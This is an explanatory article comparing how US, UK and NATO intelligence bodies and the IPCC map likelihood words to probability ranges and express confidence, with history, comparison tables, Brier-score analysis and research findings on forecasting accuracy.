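# Probability words in US, UK and NATO intelligence and in IPCC climate reports

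## Why these bodies attach numbers to words

Intelligence analysts and climate scientists often have to report things they are not sure of. They mostly express this uncertainty in words, saying that an attack is "unlikely" or that a trend will "very likely" continue. Different writers and readers take these words to mean different things, so four bodies have published scales that tie each word to a range of probability. They are the US intelligence community, the UK intelligence assessment community, NATO and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. A word or phrase on such a scale is a likelihood term, and its range is the term's band. The bands differ between bodies, so "likely" means something slightly different in a British assessment than in an American one.

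### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that a Soviet-bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which had overseen the draft. Kent (1964) recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

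Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board the same question, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. They had all approved the same sentence while disagreeing this widely about how likely an attack was. This is worse than the trouble with the State Department, because a reader who is unsure of a phrase can at least ask, as the chairman did, whereas the Board members thought they had already agreed. The estimate was the twenty-ninth in its series, and Kent wondered whether the Board had spent five months agreeing only on words.

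Kent found the same confusion elsewhere in intelligence work. Military attachés graded their reports from 1 to 6, with "possibly true" in the middle, as if it meant middling odds. Photointerpreters called a building's function "possible" when it was more likely than any other function they had considered. Kent wanted to keep "possible" for things that were neither certain nor ruled out and whose odds nobody could give. His rule barred any modifier, so analysts could not have written "serious possibility".

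Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer who also sat on the Board, set out to assign odds to the rest of the vocabulary. They first gave each of eleven phrases its own odds, then realized this was foolish because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and readers would not have picked them up from the words anyway. So they started again from the numbers and allowed only five steps between certainty and impossibility.

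| Likelihood term | Kent and Foster's figure | As a range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 | 2–12% |

The figures, written out as ranges, leave gaps, so an analyst who put the chance of a coup at 15% had no term for it. Kent was also not perfectly consistent. His note to readers explained "unlikely" as about one chance in four, while the table centers "probably not" on 30%. This would not have bothered him much, since he meant the figures as rough. He did worry that, even with the table, an analyst who called a 30% chance of something grave "improbable" would probably leave the reader less concerned than intended.

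Kent's scale never became official. He disparagingly called his opponents the "poets", and one of them accused him of giving language a bogus precision through artificial definitions. Kent accepted their best argument, that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer expresses it. The vocabulary also kept growing. General Walter Bedell Smith, who ran the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), seems to have introduced "we believe" himself, and no drafter would object that the phrase was not on the list. Kent gave up on printing the chart in the back of every estimate and settled for persuading colleagues one at a time.

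### The 1976 trial of percentages

The obvious remedy for unclear probability words is to print the number. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, tried this in January 1976. Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, reconstructs the episode from declassified files and an interview with Lt. Gen. Samuel Wilson, who became the agency's director that May. Wilson thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, so could his analysts. The strongest push came from readers, including Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, who had complained repeatedly about phrases such as "it is believed."

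The DIA added percentages to the text of selected notices, appraisals and estimates to show the probability that a judgment was right, along with a letter, A, B or C, for high, medium or low confidence in the source material. At the end of the trial it surveyed 750 readers of the notices, and 128 replied. Most of those liked the percentages and said they made them trust the judgments more, but they had little enthusiasm for the letters. In July 1976 the agency began putting percentages on all major judgments in its notices and dropped the letters.

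The survey is weak evidence, because only about one reader in six answered, and those who did are likely to be the ones who care about the matter. The DIA also asked whether readers found the numbers useful, not whether they understood the judgments better. For a study of April 1977, however, the Center for the Study of Intelligence interviewed 97 producers and consumers of intelligence and found them content with "probably" and "likely", even though they admitted that the words did not mean the same to everyone. The two results may not conflict, since the DIA surveyed defense readers, who Marchio finds have generally been keener on numbers than others.

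The practice lasted until at least August 1977 and probably continued in some form for another two years. Marchio found no document that explains its end. He gives most weight to the departures of Ellsworth in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. Wilson's successor, Lt. Gen. Eugene Tighe, had already said that he doubted whether anyone could quantify uncertainty or would find it useful. Some analysts who took part disliked the exercise for a better reason, fearing that a percentage would make a hunch look like a measurement. One of them, Don Mathis, added that the agency had trained some people too little and had not consistently checked how often its judgments came true. The lack of consistent checks was the serious problem, because without them nobody could know whether the events that DIA analysts called 70% likely happened 70% of the time.

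### Likelihood and confidence

The DIA used percentages for likelihood, which is the probability that an event happens or that a statement is true. It used letters for confidence, which is how good the grounds are for that judgment. All four of today's standards keep some version of this distinction.

Two estimates can give the same likelihood but rest on very different amounts of evidence. If you had tossed a coin ten thousand times and about half the tosses came up heads, you would put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50%. You would also say 50% for a stranger's coin that might be bent, weighted or two-headed, because you would have no reason to favor either side.

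If each coin landed heads ten times in a row, you would hardly change your estimate for the first. For the second, if you had started by treating every degree of bias as equally plausible, your estimate of the chance of heads on the next toss should rise from 50% to 11 in 12, or about 92%. Low confidence in this sense means that the number may change as evidence comes in. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) similarly describes confidence as the "soundness and stability of the foundations" under a judgment of likelihood.

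Writers easily confuse likelihood with confidence. Kent noticed that analysts liked to write "we believe it likely that", and that on his scale both "we believe" and "likely" stood for about 75%. Taken literally, the phrase would mean 75% of 75%, or about 56%, which no analyst intended. Analysts added "we believe" out of modesty about their grounds for the judgment, and Kent ruled that it should not change the odds. A scale of likelihood terms cannot make this distinction by itself, so each standard also has a separate way of expressing confidence.

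### The four standards

The US scale is in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. The directive requires every agency to apply the standards to its analytic products and makes the head of each agency responsible for this. It exempts purely law-enforcement information. The readers are the president, other policymakers and military commanders. In 2005, after the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's weapons, the major estimates began to include a box that put the likelihood terms in order but gave them no numbers. Officials drafted standards for expressing uncertainty in 2007 and 2008, but nobody approved them. In 2011 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, told the intelligence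 chiefs that without explicit numbers analysts could not communicate clearly or learn how accurate they had been. The scale was added in a revision that James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, signed on January 2, 2015. Marchio, who wrote while the revision was still in draft, called the scale an adaptation of Kent's table.

Britain's scale is the PHIA Probability Yardstick, named after the office that maintains it, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment. According to Defence Intelligence (2023), the Ministry of Defence's intelligence arm, its staff developed a common yardstick in the early 2000s, and analysts across the UK assessment community now use an updated version. They write for ministers, officials and the armed forces. Defence Intelligence has also written for the public, posting regular assessments of the war in Ukraine on Twitter, and then had to explain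 what it meant by "realistic possibility". The British guidance gives two reasons for having a scale. The first is that analysts should not print a figure such as 55%, which would look too exact because most of their judgments do not come from quantitative data. DIA analysts had raised the same objection in 1976. The second is that a fixed list of terms stops analysts from writing only that something "might" happen.

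NATO's scale is a small table in AJP-2.1, *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures*, the alliance's manual on how intelligence staffs should work. The NATO Standardization Office publishes the manual, and member states record their agreement to use it, with any reservations, in a separate document. A ratification draft of the manual describes doctrine as authoritative but requiring judgment in its application, so the obligation is looser than the American one. The manual is mainly for staff who supply intelligence from several sources to commanders of joint operations, and those commanders read the likelihood terms.

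Hundreds of authors write the IPCC's reports, which summarize thousands of studies for governments. Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first guidance on uncertainty in 2000, for the panel's third assessment report, but chapter teams interpreted it in different ways. A four-page note followed in 2005 for the fourth report, but it let the panel's three working groups choose among several approaches. In 2010 an independent review by the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, made recommendations on the treatment of uncertainty. That November a team of thirteen finished a note meant for all three groups, the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). It asked chapter teams to think early on about how to convey certainty in "calibrated language", the panel's name for its defined terms. Report authors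 judge the certainty of findings themselves, and governments then go through the summary for policymakers line by line before they approve it.

### What is in force in December 2026

ICD 203 is still in force. The U.S. Intelligence Community's public web page *IC Analytic Standards* gives June 2023 as the latest revision and still presented the directive as current in August 2026. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, included it in April 2026, and no replacement has appeared in public. The directive's two technical amendments deal with yearly training and the office that hears analysts' complaints, and they leave the scale unchanged. The current British text is dated March 24, 2025, and the UK government had listed no update by June 2026.

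The IPCC still uses the 2010 note, which it wrote for its fifth assessment report, published more than a decade ago. It chose not to revise the note before the sixth assessment, despite criticism that authors had applied it inconsistently in the fifth (Janzwood, 2020, *Confident, likely, or both?*). Work on the seventh has only just begun, and the panel does not appear to have issued new guidance for it. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), which a steering committee prepared for two workshops in February and which the panel has not endorsed, cites the 2010 note as the basis for the confidence statements in IPCC reports. It also mentions that a review of the panel's general procedures is due, so the guidance could change before the seventh report comes out.

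One standards catalogue marks the June 6, 2016 edition of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* as inactive and lists two later versions, from November 2021 and May 2022, both restricted. Another catalogue still shows NATO's 2016 agreement as current, but it may be out of date. The publicly available likelihood terms come from the ratification draft, whose statement of purpose matches the 2016 edition's word for word. Outsiders cannot tell whether the restricted versions kept the same bands, so any comparison with NATO's scale relies on its doctrine of about 2016.

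## The likelihood terms and their numeric ranges

The table below compares the four scales, with the most probable terms at the top. The US column comes from ODNI's directive, the UK column from the UK government's guidance, the NATO column from the ratification draft of NATO's manual, and the IPCC column from the note by Mastrandrea and colleagues. Each row groups terms in similar positions on their scales, though their numeric ranges often differ.

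| US | UK | NATO | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain, nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: ≈95% to <100% | No term | Virtually certain: 99–100% |
| Very likely, highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: ≈80% to ≈90% | Highly likely: more than 90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Likely, probable: 55–80% | Likely or probable: ≈55% to ≈75% | Likely: 60–90% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: ≈40% to <50% | Even chance: 40–60% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
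| Unlikely, improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: ≈25% to ≈35% | Unlikely: 10–40% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: ≈10% to ≈20% | Highly unlikely: less than 10% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Almost no chance, remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: >0% to ≈5% | No term | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |

IPCC authors may also use three extra terms where appropriate: "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%).

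### How each scale divides the range

Adjacent US bands share an endpoint, so an estimate of exactly 20% is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The directive has no rule for choosing between them, though this will rarely matter. The bands are narrowest at the extremes and widest at "likely" and "unlikely", which cover 25 points each. The scale runs from 1% to 99%, so an analyst who puts the chance of a nuclear accident at one in a thousand has no term for it. The analyst would probably write "remote", and the reader could not tell whether that meant one in a thousand or one in thirty.

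The US scale also has two sets of words for the same seven bands, one built on "likely" and the other on "probable". ODNI strongly encourages analysts to keep to one set. Analysts who mix them must add a disclaimer that the terms mean the same thing, presumably because a reader who sees both "likely" and "probable" will look for a difference.

The British bands have six gaps between them: 5–10%, 20–25%, 35–40%, 50–55%, 75–80% and 90–95%. Most of the figures have an "approximately" sign, so an analyst who settles on 22% can treat it as roughly 20% and write "highly unlikely". The gaps matter little to anyone who estimates in steps of five points, because every multiple of five from 5% to 95% has exactly one term, except 50%. "Realistic possibility" ends below 50%, with no "approximately" sign at that end, and "likely" starts at about 55%. A British analyst who thinks a ceasefire is as likely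 to hold as to collapse therefore has to choose a term that means either more or less than 50%. This may discourage analysts from avoiding a judgement, but the evidence on some questions is balanced.

The British scale is also asymmetric. An analyst who puts the chance of a coup at 60% can call it "likely" on both the US and British scales. The government's 40% chance of survival is "unlikely" on the US scale but a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The UK government says academic research informed its choice of terms and ranges, which "align as closely as possible with an average reader's understanding". If readers don't treat "likely" and "unlikely" as mirror images, that could explain the asymmetry.

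NATO's scale has only five bands. Neighboring bands share the endpoints 40% and 60%, so an estimate of 60% can be "likely" or an "even chance". The top band uses the same term for 91% and 99.9%. The scale is simple enough to use in a hurry, but a commander would surely take different precautions against a 9% chance of a chemical attack than against a 0.1% chance, and NATO calls both "highly unlikely". The same chapter of NATO's manual grades the credibility of single pieces of information, with "possibly true" in the middle and "improbable" near the bottom, without giving the grades numbers. Kent complained about much the same grading in 1964.

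The IPCC's ranges are nested. "Likely" (66% to 100%) includes "very likely" (90% to 100%), which includes "virtually certain". If an outcome has a probability of 95%, "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely" all apply. This is unusual among the scales, but it suits the findings that climate scientists report. They often give a range for a quantity, such as future sea-level rise, and use a likelihood term for the chance that the true value lies in that range. If they write "likely", they mean that the chance is at least about two in three, so the term is still correct if the chance is higher.

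The IPCC's official range for "likely" is 66–100%, but a reader could reasonably take the word to mean 66–90%, the part of the range below "very likely". In ordinary conversation, people who think something very likely tend to say so. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage the same inference by asking authors to choose the language that conveys the most information.

The note also lets authors treat the boundaries as "fuzzy", so they don't have to settle whether 65% is "likely". When authors know enough, it recommends giving a range such as 90–95%, or a full probability distribution, instead of a term. It advises against using "about as likely as not" to mean that the probability is unknown.

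### The same word on different scales

"Likely" and "unlikely" are the only terms that appear on all four scales. The four ranges for "likely" all overlap only between 66% and 75%, and those for "unlikely" only between 25% and 33%. A reader who sees "likely" without knowing which scale the author used can conclude only that the probability is at least about 55%.

The worst conflict is over "highly likely", which means about 80–90% in Britain and more than 90% in NATO. The two ranges do not overlap, even though Britain is a NATO member. If a British analyst sees an 85% chance that a brigade will attack and writes "highly likely", a commander who uses NATO's table will read this as more than 90%. The error is more dangerous at the other end of the scale, where a British analyst may use "highly unlikely" for a 15% chance of an ambush and the commander will read it as less than 10%.

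"Very likely" causes less confusion because the US and IPCC ranges overlap from 90% to 95%. The closest match is at the extremes, where both the US and Britain start "almost certain" at 95% and end "remote" at about 5%.

It also helps to start from the probability and see which term each body would use.

| Probability | US | UK | NATO | IPCC (narrowest term) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | No term | Remote chance | Highly unlikely | Exceptionally unlikely |
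| 7% | Very unlikely | Gap | Highly unlikely | Very unlikely |
| 42% | Unlikely | Realistic possibility | Even chance | About as likely as not |
| 52% | Roughly even chance | Gap | Even chance | About as likely as not |
| 58% | Likely | Likely | Even chance | About as likely as not |
| 85% | Very likely | Highly likely | Likely | Likely |

The three intelligence scales use terms for a 42% chance that give different impressions. Readers may set a risk aside if it is called "unlikely" but prepare for it if it is called a "realistic possibility". For chances of 52% and 58%, IPCC reports could also use "more likely than not".

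A reader with all four tables still cannot reliably convert one body's terms into another's. The US "very likely" covers 80–95%, which overlaps both NATO's "likely" and its "highly likely". A liaison officer restating an American judgment in NATO's terms has to ask its author what number they had in mind. The scales are meant to make that question unnecessary, and they mostly can within one organization but not between allies.

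### What rounding costs

Even a reader who knows the right scale loses some information, because an analyst who thinks an event is 81% likely and one who thinks it is 88% likely both write "very likely". The Brier score can measure this loss. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not.

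Suppose the true probability is p and the forecaster reports q. The score is (1 − q)² with probability p, and q² with probability 1 − p, so the expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first part, p(1 − p), is unavoidable, because even someone who knows the true probability does not know what will happen. The second part, (p − q)², is the penalty for reporting q when the true probability is p.

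Suppose an analyst correctly judges a probability to be 88% but reports only the term, and a reader looks up the term's range and assumes the midpoint.

| Scale | Term for 88% | Midpoint | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Very likely | 87.5% | 0.000025 |
| UK | Highly likely | 85% | 0.0009 |
| IPCC | Likely | 83% | 0.0025 |
| NATO | Likely | 75% | 0.0169 |

The unavoidable part of the expected score is about 0.106, so NATO's term makes the score 16% worse, while the US term makes almost no difference. The IPCC's "likely" (66–100%) includes "very likely" (90–100%), so its added error depends on how the reader interprets the overlap. If they take "likely" to mean only 66–90%, the midpoint drops from 83% to 78% and the added error rises to 0.01.

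The US scale does so well here partly because 88% happens to be very close to the midpoint of a US band. At 81%, the US term would add 0.0042 to the error, more than NATO's 0.0036 and about ten times the IPCC's 0.0004. Over many forecasts, the width of the bands matters more. If the true probabilities are spread evenly across a band of width w, the average added error is w²/12, so doubling the width quadruples the added error. The average is 0.0075 for NATO's "likely", 0.0052 for the American one and 0.0033 for the British one.

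### A test on real forecasts

This assumes that the analyst's 88% is right. If analysts cannot tell 88% from 81%, rounding does not make their estimates less accurate, and it might even help those who are overconfident. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using data from the Good Judgment Project, which collected forecasts for tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored. The data cover 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

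The volunteers gave their forecasts as numbers. Friedman and colleagues rounded each number to the midpoint of its band and measured how much worse the Brier scores became. They did this for the 2015 US bands and for scales of seven, three and two equal bands. The three-band scale represents the practice of giving only a confidence level, as if "high confidence" were a probability. The two-band scale represents phrases such as "we assess", which imply little more than that a judgment is probably true. They averaged the scores within each question and compared questions, to avoid counting many related forecasts as independent evidence.

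The table gives the average loss across questions, with the median in brackets. Superforecasters are the people the project picked each year as its top 2%.

| Forecasters | US bands | Seven equal bands | Three equal bands | Two equal bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% (0.9%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
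| Trained groups | 0.8% (0.9%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% (1.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Friedman and colleagues emphasize that the US bands consistently made forecasts less accurate, which is true of every group. But for most people the loss was under 1%, which few policymakers would notice. The large losses came from using only two or three bands. Superforecasters lost the most on every scale, although their percentage losses look large partly because their scores were very good to begin with. For example, a score that goes from 0.01 to 0.02 is 100% worse but still excellent.

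The US bands did better on average than seven equal ones because so many forecasts were close to 0% or 100%. About 19% were exactly 0% or 100%. Equal bands change a forecast of 0% to about 7%, while the US bands change it to about 3%. But the researchers note that the wide US bands for "likely" and "unlikely" make most individual forecasts slightly worse.

Overconfidence does show up at the extremes. When the researchers rounded everyone's forecasts to seven equal bands, the median score for the most extreme forecasts improved by 0.5%. Their average score also improved under a logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily. But under the Brier score, rounding worsened superforecasters' scores by an average of 86% at the extremes and only 2% in the middle, so they evidently had good reason to say 2% instead of 7%.

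Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of bands at which rounding caused no statistically detectable loss of accuracy. It averaged about six across questions and exceeded seven on 42% of them. The average superforecaster needed about eleven. For a typical man who was not a superforecaster, their simplest regression implies fewer than four. That figure is probably too low, because one person's forecasts are often too few to reveal a small loss. Working in a team and an hour of training were both associated with a higher number, while education and numeracy made no clear difference.

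The volunteers were not professional analysts, and they made their forecasts on average only 76 days before a question closed. The result may not carry over to judgments about the next decade, or about whether a country already has a secret weapons program. But professionals may well match the volunteers. The researchers cite Mandel and Barnes, who found the forecasts in Canadian intelligence reports surprisingly well calibrated, meaning events happened about as often as the analysts had predicted.

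A bigger limitation is that nobody in this comparison wrote or read a likelihood term. The researchers did the rounding themselves and assumed that readers know each term's band and pick its midpoint. Many readers do not follow the bands, so the loss in practice is probably larger. The comparison also left out the British, NATO and IPCC scales.

### Seven bands or four

In *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece on the national security website The Cipher Brief, a former US analyst proposes cutting the seven US bands to four. "Unlikely" would cover anything under 30%, and "possible" would cover 30–50%, although Kent wanted no odds attached to "possible".

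The analyst argues that four bands would be easier to use, that analysts would use them more often and that their judgments would be more accurate. The first argument partly misdescribes the present scale. The analyst describes weighing probabilities in five-point steps and asks whether anyone can forecast human behavior that finely, but only the two outermost US bands are that narrow, and "likely" covers 25 points. Fewer boundaries would still mean fewer debates about matters such as which side of 80% a judgment falls on. The analyst remembers sitting through debates over "likely" and "very likely" that made no difference to the customer.

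The argument about accuracy is the weakest. A wider band is more likely to contain the true probability only because it rules out less. If "unlikely" covers everything below 30%, its midpoint is 15%, and using that as the forecast for an event with a 2% chance adds 0.0169 to the expected Brier score. The US term "remote" adds 0.0001. Friedman and colleagues found that three equal bands reduced accuracy by 11.8% on average and seven reduced it by 1.9%. They did not report results for four bands, but the loss would probably fall between those figures, and the best forecasters would lose the most accuracy.

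The argument about use is much better. The analyst has written and edited thousands of assessments and recalls that only a tiny percentage used the official framework. Analysts mostly wrote "likely" and "unlikely". If this is typical, four bands should be compared with something close to two, with which the volunteers lost 31%. A four-band scale would be better than the seven-band one that analysts ignore, provided they used it. There is a hint of the problem in the piece itself, which describes something as "likely, and more than probable", though the two words mean the same on the US scale.

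This is one person's recollection, however, and The Cipher Brief offers no evidence that analysts who ignore seven bands would use four. The author deliberately did not show the draft to any current or former analysts. The tournament gives some reason to doubt the idea, because the volunteers could be as coarse as they liked and mostly chose finer steps than the official terms allow. About half their forecasts were multiples of ten, and another quarter were other multiples of five. But they had signed up to forecast, and typing a number into a box is easier than working a likelihood term into a paragraph. An agency could test the idea by giving some analysts four bands and others seven, then checking how often each group used them and how accurate its judgments were. On present evidence the seven bands are worth keeping, since most forecasters lose very little accuracy with them and the problem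 seems to be that analysts do not use them.

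## How each system expresses confidence

The four systems differ even more on confidence than on likelihood, because they disagree about what to rate.

| System | Confidence levels | Basis of the rating | Rule for combining it with likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Not defined; agencies use high, moderate and low | Logic, evidence and understanding of the topic | Not in the same sentence |
| UK | High, moderate, low | Information base, analytical rigor, complexity and volatility | None in the published guidance |
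| NATO | High, moderate, low | Mainly the quality and number of sources | None alongside the definitions |
| IPCC | Very high, high, medium, low, very low | Evidence and agreement | Likelihood should come with high or very high confidence |

### The United States

ODNI's directive allows American analysts to base their confidence in a judgment on the logic and evidence behind it and on how well they understand the topic. The directive gives "high confidence" as an example of a level but does not list or define the levels. Analysts may leave out a confidence level, but they must explain what makes them uncertain, such as old or missing information, and how far the judgment depends on assumptions. If they use a level, they must not put it in the same sentence as a likelihood term.

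This rule grew out of years of inconsistent practice, which researchers at the National Intelligence University described in a 2019 paper that ODNI (2024) later released. Analysts rarely used explicit confidence levels before the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, which used them without explaining them. The 2007 version of ICD 203 then required analysts to state their level of confidence but did not define the levels either. Most agencies adopted high, moderate and low but used different criteria for them. They all gave the most weight to the quality of the sources, while some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. "Moderate confidence" could therefore reflect doubtful sources at one agency and a hard question at another.

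Senior readers complained that they could not follow sentences with both a likelihood and a confidence level. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered that the two appear in separate statements in the President's Daily Brief and in the products of the National Intelligence Council, which writes the major estimates. The 2015 directive extended this rule to every agency. Separating the two ratings stops readers from blending them, but readers still have to guess what a confidence level means.

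The researchers found that the confusion continued, with agencies still issuing new guidance in December 2018. Most products seemed to default to "moderate", and readers learn very little from a rating that rarely changes. The paper's four options were to improve the guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it or do nothing. The directive still has no definitions.

### Britain and NATO

British analysts use an evaluation tool to rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. It covers the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. An analyst with excellent sources on a ceasefire might still choose a lower rating because the situation changes every day. The UK government does not explain in its guidance how the tool weighs these three factors, so a reader cannot tell from a "low" rating which of them caused it.

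British analysts also write a statement alongside the confidence rating, explaining where the remaining uncertainty comes from, how it affects the judgment and, where appropriate, what would increase confidence. This statement is more useful than the rating, because a minister who reads only "low confidence" cannot tell whether to pay for more intelligence or accept that nobody can know yet.

NATO defines its confidence levels mainly by the sources behind a judgment. High confidence requires good information from more than one means of collection, and it must be possible to make a clear judgment. Moderate confidence covers evidence that is open to several interpretations, or that is credible but lacks corroboration. Low confidence is for fragmentary information or sources of doubtful reliability. Staff may express confidence, probability or both, but the part of the manual that defines the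 levels gives no rule for combining the two.

These definitions are easy to apply, but they rely too heavily on the number of sources. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, criticize American guidelines for the same reason, since a single decisive source can be enough, just as one credible eyewitness can justify a conviction. NATO's "clear judgment" is also ambiguous. If excellent evidence shows an attack is as likely as not, it is unclear whether the analyst has made a clear judgment and can claim high confidence.

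### The IPCC

IPCC authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. They can report these ratings directly, as in "limited evidence, high agreement", or combine them into one of five confidence levels. The grid below shows what Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to report for each combination.

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
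|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Confidence or likelihood if possible | Confidence or likelihood if possible | Confidence or likelihood |
| Medium agreement | No specific rule | No specific rule | Confidence or likelihood if possible |
| Low agreement | Evidence and agreement only | No specific rule | Confidence or likelihood if possible |

Confidence increases towards the top right of the grid, but two teams could assign different levels to the same combination. Authors should present findings with "low" or "very low" confidence only for areas of major concern, and should explain why they are presenting them. They should not treat confidence as a probability. This was a change from the 2005 note, which, as Janzwood points out, attached odds such as 8 in 10 to the confidence levels.

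IPCC authors may state a likelihood when they can work out a probability from observations, models or expert judgment. Their confidence should then be high or very high, and they don't need to state it. "Likely" on its own therefore implies good evidence in an IPCC report, but not in an American assessment. The note is not entirely consistent, because another paragraph merely allows authors to leave out their confidence level when it is high or very high. This suggests that they could give a likelihood with medium confidence if they stated the confidence level.

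The rules favor giving only a confidence level when authors know only the direction of a change or its order of magnitude, or when they can give a range but not the probability that the true value lies in it. If they barely understand the process, they should report only evidence and agreement, without a confidence level.

### One judgment in four systems

Suppose analysts think there is a 70% chance that a ceasefire will last six months. They have only two reports, and both trace back to the same rebel spokesman. They might word the judgment as follows.

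| System | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| US | The ceasefire is likely to last six months. We have low confidence in this judgment because both reports trace back to one rebel spokesman. |
| UK | The ceasefire is likely to last six months. Our analytical confidence is low because we have only one original source and do not know what the rebel commanders intend. Reporting from the commanders would increase it. |
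| NATO | The ceasefire is likely to last six months (low confidence). |
| IPCC | The ceasefire will last six months (low confidence). |

The three intelligence versions are similar, although NATO's "likely" covers a wider range and the American "low" depends on the agency's criteria. The IPCC version differs because it omits the 70%. That figure falls within the IPCC's range for "likely", but the evidence is too limited for the high confidence that the term should imply. The wording in the table assumes that the analysts agree. If they don't, they should write only "limited evidence, low agreement".

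A reader could easily take the IPCC version to mean that the ceasefire will probably fail. This would be a serious fault in a briefing for a commander who has to decide today whether to send an aid convoy. It matters less in a climate assessment, which can leave a weak finding out of the summary or explain it at length in a chapter. The IPCC's rule also prevents a precise-looking probability from being attached to a poorly understood process. Intelligence analysts usually have to answer the question even when their evidence is weak, so they need a way to say "likely, but we have little to go on".

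### How IPCC authors apply the rules

In a 2020 study, Janzwood counted the calibrated terms in three IPCC special reports, on 1.5°C of warming, on land, and on the oceans and ice. The count covered the chapters, their executive summaries and the summaries for policymakers. Janzwood then interviewed 14 people who had either helped write the land and ocean reports or trained and supported authors as IPCC officials.

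Confidence terms made up between 79% and 98.5% of the calibrated terms in the three summaries for policymakers. Likelihood terms made up only 6.4% in the summary of the 1.5°C report, partly because much of the research on land use and social effects does not produce probabilities. In the 1.5°C report, 71% of the likelihood terms came from a single chapter, whose authors included 42% of the report's authors with experience in the physical-science working group.

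Ratings of evidence and agreement were common in the chapters but almost absent from the summaries for policymakers, which also left out nearly all findings with low certainty. Authors told Janzwood that space was short and that governments wanted to hear what scientists knew rather than what they did not. A minister who reads only the summary will therefore see mostly the firmest findings and may think the science is more settled than it is.

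The interviews also showed that authors disagreed about what the scales meant. Most converted evidence and agreement into confidence more or less by formula, but two thought a confidence level added something, because authors who gave one were taking personal responsibility for the judgment. Most saw likelihood as the result of a particular model or analysis and confidence as a judgment of whether to believe that result, but one treated "very confident" and "very likely" as much the same. They also disagreed about whether a likelihood term on its own implied high confidence, as it is meant to under the 2010 note.

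One glacier team could analyze its projections quantitatively, but reported "medium confidence" instead of a likelihood because the models were fairly simple. This follows the note's rule, but the author who described the case said that the team had not done this consistently and was unsure whether it should. Authors blamed many of the inconsistencies on lack of time, and some added the calibrated terms only at the end of the writing.

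Janzwood recommends telling IPCC authors explicitly that a likelihood term implies high confidence in the underlying analysis, but not necessarily in the finding, and having them state their confidence in the finding separately. That would bring the IPCC closer to the intelligence systems, though one interviewee thought using both scales would confuse writers and readers. Only two of the 14 interviewees had worked on a physical-science report, so the interviews provide little evidence about physical scientists, who use likelihood most.

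### Why keep confidence separate

The best reason to report confidence separately is that it can show readers how easily new information could change the judgment. Suppose the analysts expect to interview a rebel commander next week. They think there is a 60% chance that the interview will raise their estimate for the ceasefire to 90%, and a 40% chance that it will lower the estimate to 40%. Their estimate today is 70%, because 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%. Another team also says 70% but expects the interview to move its estimate only to 68% or 72%. If the convoy can wait a week, the first team's reader should probably wait. The second team's reader has no reason to delay, because the interview would almost certainly not change the decision.

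Friedman and Zeckhauser call this responsiveness to new information. They distinguish it from the reliability of the available evidence and from the range of reasonable opinion, which is how far apart sensible estimates could be. Responsiveness mattered in the search for Osama bin Laden. In the fall of 2010 intelligence officials told President Obama that bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and he asked them to find out more. By the following spring they had run out of feasible ways to do so, and waiting longer increased the risk that the occupants would leave.

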